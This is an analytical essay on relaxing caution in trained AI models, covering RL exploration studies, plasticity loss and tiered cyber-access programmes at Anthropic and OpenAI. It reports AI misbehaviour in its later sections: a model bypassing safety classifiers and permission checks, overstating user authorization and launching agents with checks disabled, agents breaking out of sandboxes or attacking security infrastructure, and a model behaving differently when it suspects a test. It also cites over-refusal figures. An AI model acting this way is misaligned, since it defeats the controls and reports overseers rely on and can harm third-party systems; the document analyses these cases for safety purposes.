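If resets gave a model enough freedom to change, long training should add new abilities without removing old ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on NVIDIA's training run, tested this on two versions of the ProRL model in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave the original and trained models up to thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions and counted how many questions each model solved at least once.

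| Model | Solved by both | Newly solved | No longer solved | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

The trained models were much better on the first attempt. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one try and the original solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% in one try and the original solved 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL solved 30% and the original solved 40%. Some of the changes will be due to chance, because very rare successes are easy to miss, but chance alone is unlikely to produce over three times as many losses as gains.

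*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training expanded models' abilities more in some areas. The trained models solved logic puzzles that the original models could not, perhaps because such puzzles are rarer in pretraining data than mathematics or code. On competition mathematics, a trained 7-billion-parameter model eventually fell behind its original as the number of attempts grew, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout.

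Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that even with resets, ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps and then got worse with more training. They restarted its progress by drawing 512 answers per problem instead of 16. Their analysis, which considers one token at a time, finds that a correct token the model doesn't sample can lose probability as training adjusts the others. Larger samples miss fewer tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 has an 85% chance of never appearing in 16 draws, but only a 0.6% chance in 512.

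This suggests that too little exploration was limiting the model, which a weaker penalty would not necessarily have fixed. A smaller increase in sampling may do little. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 answers per problem to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems when given many attempts, but still fewer than the original model. A developer who wants an agent to find strategies that caution kept it from trying may therefore need to generate many more samples as well as relax the penalty.

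### Can a network become too hard to retrain?

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated it in many kinds of network by training them on long sequences of image-recognition tasks. Penalizing large weights reduced the problem considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units and appeared to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely.

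*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same loss of plasticity in small language models of 5 to 314 million parameters, trained on one language after another. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but the increase was less than proportional to their size. The loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant. The paper concludes that size alone probably won't prevent it.

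Loss of plasticity is probably a minor obstacle to a single change from cautious to bold training. The ProRL model had already trained for thousands of steps when larger samples made it start improving again, and it adapted quickly when the researchers doubled the length of text it could handle, according to NVIDIA's report. Loss of plasticity could matter more for an agent that developers repeatedly loosen and tighten over years. They could check for it by training an earlier saved copy on the same new data. If the earlier copy learned much faster, the current network would have lost some of its ability to learn, and restarting from the saved copy might take less compute than continuing.

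### Losing caution by accident

All of these methods take deliberate effort, but fine-tuning may also weaken caution in the weights unintentionally. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning safety-trained language models on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals.

The same weights support many behaviours, and training on a new task preserves an old behaviour only if the data or the loss rewards it. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* describes this in control agents, which tend to forget whatever the new task doesn't require once the old data is gone. If the new task includes no situations that call for caution, nothing in the training preserves the agent's caution.

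This kind of erosion is not a usable way to make an agent bolder. A developer usually wants to relax one restriction by a known amount and leave the others alone, but erosion can weaken several at once by amounts the developer didn't choose. Caution in the weights is hard to adjust exactly, but it isn't permanent, so developers need to repeat their safety tests after any further training, even training unrelated to safety.

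### Training once for a range of settings

Developers can avoid some retraining by making the degree of caution an input to the network. During training, they draw a caution level c at random for each example and show it to the policy along with the situation. A simple version of the objective is

E_c[E_π[Q(s, a)] - c · KL(π(· | s, c) ‖ π_ref)]

where π(· | s, c) is the policy's behaviour in situation s at caution level c. The network learns a whole family of policies, and an operator can later choose among them by changing one number.

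Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose user sets how close it stays to the policy that produced its data. The user can start with familiar behaviour, gradually allow larger departures, and stop if performance drops or the agent becomes too unfamiliar. This is useful in offline learning because developers can't tune the setting properly without trying the agent in its real environment.

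*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network that learns value estimates at many degrees of conservatism. The agent adjusts the degree while it acts, based on what it has observed. The method outperformed existing conservative methods on several control tasks. Because the agent can make itself less cautious, an operator who wants to control that decision has to limit the range of conservatism it may use.

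Training a network for a range of settings is harder than training it for one, because it has to divide its capacity among them. Developers also have to test all the settings, not just the two ends of the range. In the five-action example, true value under a KL penalty is highest near β = 2, so testing only β = 4 and β = 1 would miss the peak.

The input works reliably only within the range used in training, because the network never received feedback on any other value. For example, if developers train a policy on penalties between 4 and 1, the ideal probability of the exploit E rises from 0.022 to 0.145 as the penalty falls across that range, then jumps to 0.524 at a penalty of 0.5. A network extrapolating to that last figure could easily be wrong. In offline learning, even at its boldest trained setting, the agent also has no reliable estimates for actions missing from the dataset, so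 going further requires new experience and another training run.

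## How is caution relaxed in deployed models, and who should be able to do it?

A deployed language model may refuse a request because of its training or its prompt, or a separate filter may block the request. Anthropic and OpenAI relax some of these restrictions for vetted customers. The restrictions are strictest in cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge can be used to protect or harm. They mostly guard against human misuse rather than reward hacking, but they still count as conservatism because they also block some legitimate work.

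### One set of weights with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

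In cybersecurity, the difference comes from a filter outside the policy, which does much the same job as a shield. A probe that reads the network's internal activity screens all of Fable's traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

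The filter triggered consistently on every cybersecurity test Anthropic tried, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A customer who moves from Fable to Mythos gets that ability immediately.

Mythos itself is still somewhat cautious. It refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the prompt on Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version from training, with no safeguards.

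In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with what it calls reduced blocking classifiers. This relaxes caution mainly in the filter outside the model. Anthropic tested the levels on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten multistage cyber operations, each attempted five times, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

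| Access | Work it allows | Who can apply | Result of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Code review, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application needed | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Also malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | 46 blocked at some point, 4 completed |
| Red Team | Also authorized simulated attacks | Organizations | None blocked, 34 completed |
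| Specialized | Also authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | No separate trial |

The Red Team success rate was 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports 67.6% for the model without any safeguards, so relaxing the filter seems to have restored all the performance it had blocked. With 50 trials, though, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and it is larger if attempts at the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. Both figures also come from the same weights, so they don't show how a model that had never learned to refuse would have scored.

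Anthropic loosened the public filter again in November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams on a government cloud service.

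### When the caution is in the weights

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, relaxes caution at two layers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue level removes the outside safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. The Red level gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further to refuse less and to do better at specialized security work. OpenAI then measured how often each version completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits.

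| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside safeguards accounts for half a point of the 93.5-point difference between the first row and the last. The filter may still have been strong, because if it and the trained refusals stop the same requests, removing either one alone changes almost nothing. An operator who had only the Blue switch could choose its least cautious setting and still have a model that refused nearly all of this work.

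The 95.0% figure measures how often the model responds, not how well. On OpenAI's test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on other exploit tests. The extra training therefore changed several abilities along with the refusals, and a security team might want both models.

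We can't use these figures to rank the two companies' safeguards, because the tests used different tasks and counted different things. The figures do show that an outside switch can control nearly all of a model's caution on one set of tasks and almost none of it on another.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. This means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, outside classifiers and later detection of misuse as layers of protection.

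OpenAI put more of the caution into Astra's weights than it had with Sol. In tests where people or programs tried to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Additional monitors follow Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop work that looks unauthorized. When they do, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

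A small group of testers gets Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. OpenAI does not say whether Blue removes all of Astra's outside safeguards, as Blue does for Sol, or only adjusts them. OpenAI also applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, but does not say whether this boundary comes from instructions, a classifier or different weights. It expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

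### Who holds the switch

Developers decide what each level of access to their relaxed models permits and who qualifies. At Anthropic, the US government also helps review applicants for Specialized Access. The government has influenced access to whole models as well. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported in June that Anthropic was restoring access to Mythos for selected organizations after getting the government's permission.

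Customers then control access within their own organizations. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page, approval on most products takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to a particular workspace or role, for up to 75 people under Red Team Access and 25 under Specialized Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some uses, such as extortion and physical damage, stay prohibited at every level.

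A model should not be able to change its own level of access. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a few very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than another recent Claude model to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify. Both findings are reasons to check a person's authority outside the conversation and to keep the controls where the agent can't reach them.

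### Arguments for making caution easy to relax

A developer that can loosen a filter quickly can reasonably start with a strict one. Anthropic gave this reason in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June announcement of the previous versions. It had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and the November reduction followed.

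Developers are more likely to hear about legitimate work that a filter blocks than about misuse that it misses, because people who get harmful help won't complain. Quick correction therefore tends to make a filter more permissive, unless the developer looks equally hard for missed misuse. Anthropic argued for waiting while it was expanding Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for giving selected organizations access to Mythos. It said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which to its knowledge no AI developer had yet built.

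Adjustable safeguards also let a developer match caution to evidence about the user. A single setting for everyone has to suit the least trustworthy person who might use the model, which makes it too strict for security professionals. Many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A developer can also relax caution for a task instead of a person. Anthropic's enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security without qualifying for direct access to the model.

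But vetting a user doesn't show how the agent itself will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises approved customers to isolate these agents from sensitive systems and have a separate reviewer check risky actions.

Evidence about the model can be subjective too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are still ultimately based on "vibes". He agrees with most of them, but doubts that the method would detect a sudden change in capability among many small increases.

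Filters outside the model also preserve abilities that someone may need later. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities. A model with those skills trained out could not have done this. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, finds the cybersecurity and biology filters sensitive and sometimes frustrating, but he accepts that Anthropic has the right to use them and notes that users are notified when one triggers. He objects to a separate restriction on developing advanced language models.

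### Arguments against

Caution that can be switched off may be off when it is needed, because someone made a mistake or didn't expect to need it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has since concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, but those safeguards did not cover the environment where the agents were running.

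OpenAI then built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence for putting some caution in the weights, where it still works even if nobody switches on a filter. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond situations like those OpenAI tested.

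Developers can also design the controls so that mistakes lead to more caution. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator can't assign relaxed access to the default workspace. If an organization exceeds its limit on approved users, every workspace loses relaxed access until the organization is back within the limit.

Commercial pressure is harder to guard against by design. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the model's gradual release frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised broader access soon. This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, but when a company can relax a restriction just by changing a setting, little prevents it from doing so when users complain.

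Retraining gives limited protection against the same pressure. OpenAI presents the higher completion rate of GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to security researchers whose requests the earlier model kept refusing. The training took longer than changing a setting would have, but customers still got a less cautious model. A developer can better resist this pressure if it publishes in advance its conditions for relaxing caution and lets someone outside the company check whether it has met them.

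Another objection is that safeguards outside the weights don't protect copied weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so someone who stole either model's weights would have the more capable product and could run it without the separate classifier. Trained refusals would remain in the stolen weights, but further training can erode them, so they would offer only partial protection.

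Relaxing caution through training has a similar problem, because it produces a second set of weights with fewer refusals, and a thief who took that copy would have less caution to overcome. A developer that keeps one cautious model and relaxes only its outside filter doesn't create this second copy. Under both approaches, the developer has to secure the weights, including those of any helpful-only version kept for testing.

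### Evidence to gather before relaxing caution

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax caution in stages. OpenAI started with a few testers. Anthropic reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users before extending the programme to Mythos. Working in stages limits the damage from a wrong decision. Agents trained behind a shield also did better when it was removed gradually rather than suddenly.

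A first stage without incidents is limited evidence that wider access is safe. If a developer sees no serious incidents in 1,000 trial sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 incidents per million sessions. Vetted testers are also less likely than the public to misuse a model, so their record can support wider access for similar users but not for everyone.

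The developer also needs a measure of true value that is separate from the numbers it is trying to improve. The number of blocked requests is a poor guide because it falls whether a filter becomes more accurate or just looser.

| Filter (invented example) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 900 | 995 |
| More accurate | 95 | 353 | 448 |
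| Merely looser | 43 | 405 | 448 |

Both changes cut blocks by 55%, the reduction Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2, but the looser filter lets through 57 harmful requests instead of 5. Anthropic's statement that robustness is unchanged matters more than the 55% reduction, and ideally an outside tester would confirm it.

Counting vulnerabilities has the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) accepts that its partners have found many vulnerabilities but have not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Someone still has to verify and repair each flaw, and Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic has not published what share of the 129,000 has been fixed. The share repaired and the speed of repair would be closer measures of what defenders want.

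Tests of the model's own behaviour need similar care. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model had to escape to solve most of the tasks. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This fall is a weaker reason to relax caution than it would normally be, because part of it may come from the model recognizing the test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Monitoring during a small first release can help to check whether the improvement holds in ordinary work.

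The developer should test whether it can restore caution before it needs to. For an outside filter, it should restore the stricter setting during a trial and check that the change also reaches sessions already in progress. For a retrained model, it should keep the cautious version available and confirm that customers can return to it. Developers also have to notice the problem before they can respond. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened, so even a switch that worked instantly could not have been used in response until then.

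Anthropic requires most participants in its verification programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, which should shorten that delay. Restoring the old setting can't take back an exploit that a customer has already saved, so the first group with access should be small enough for the developer to trace what each member did with the model.
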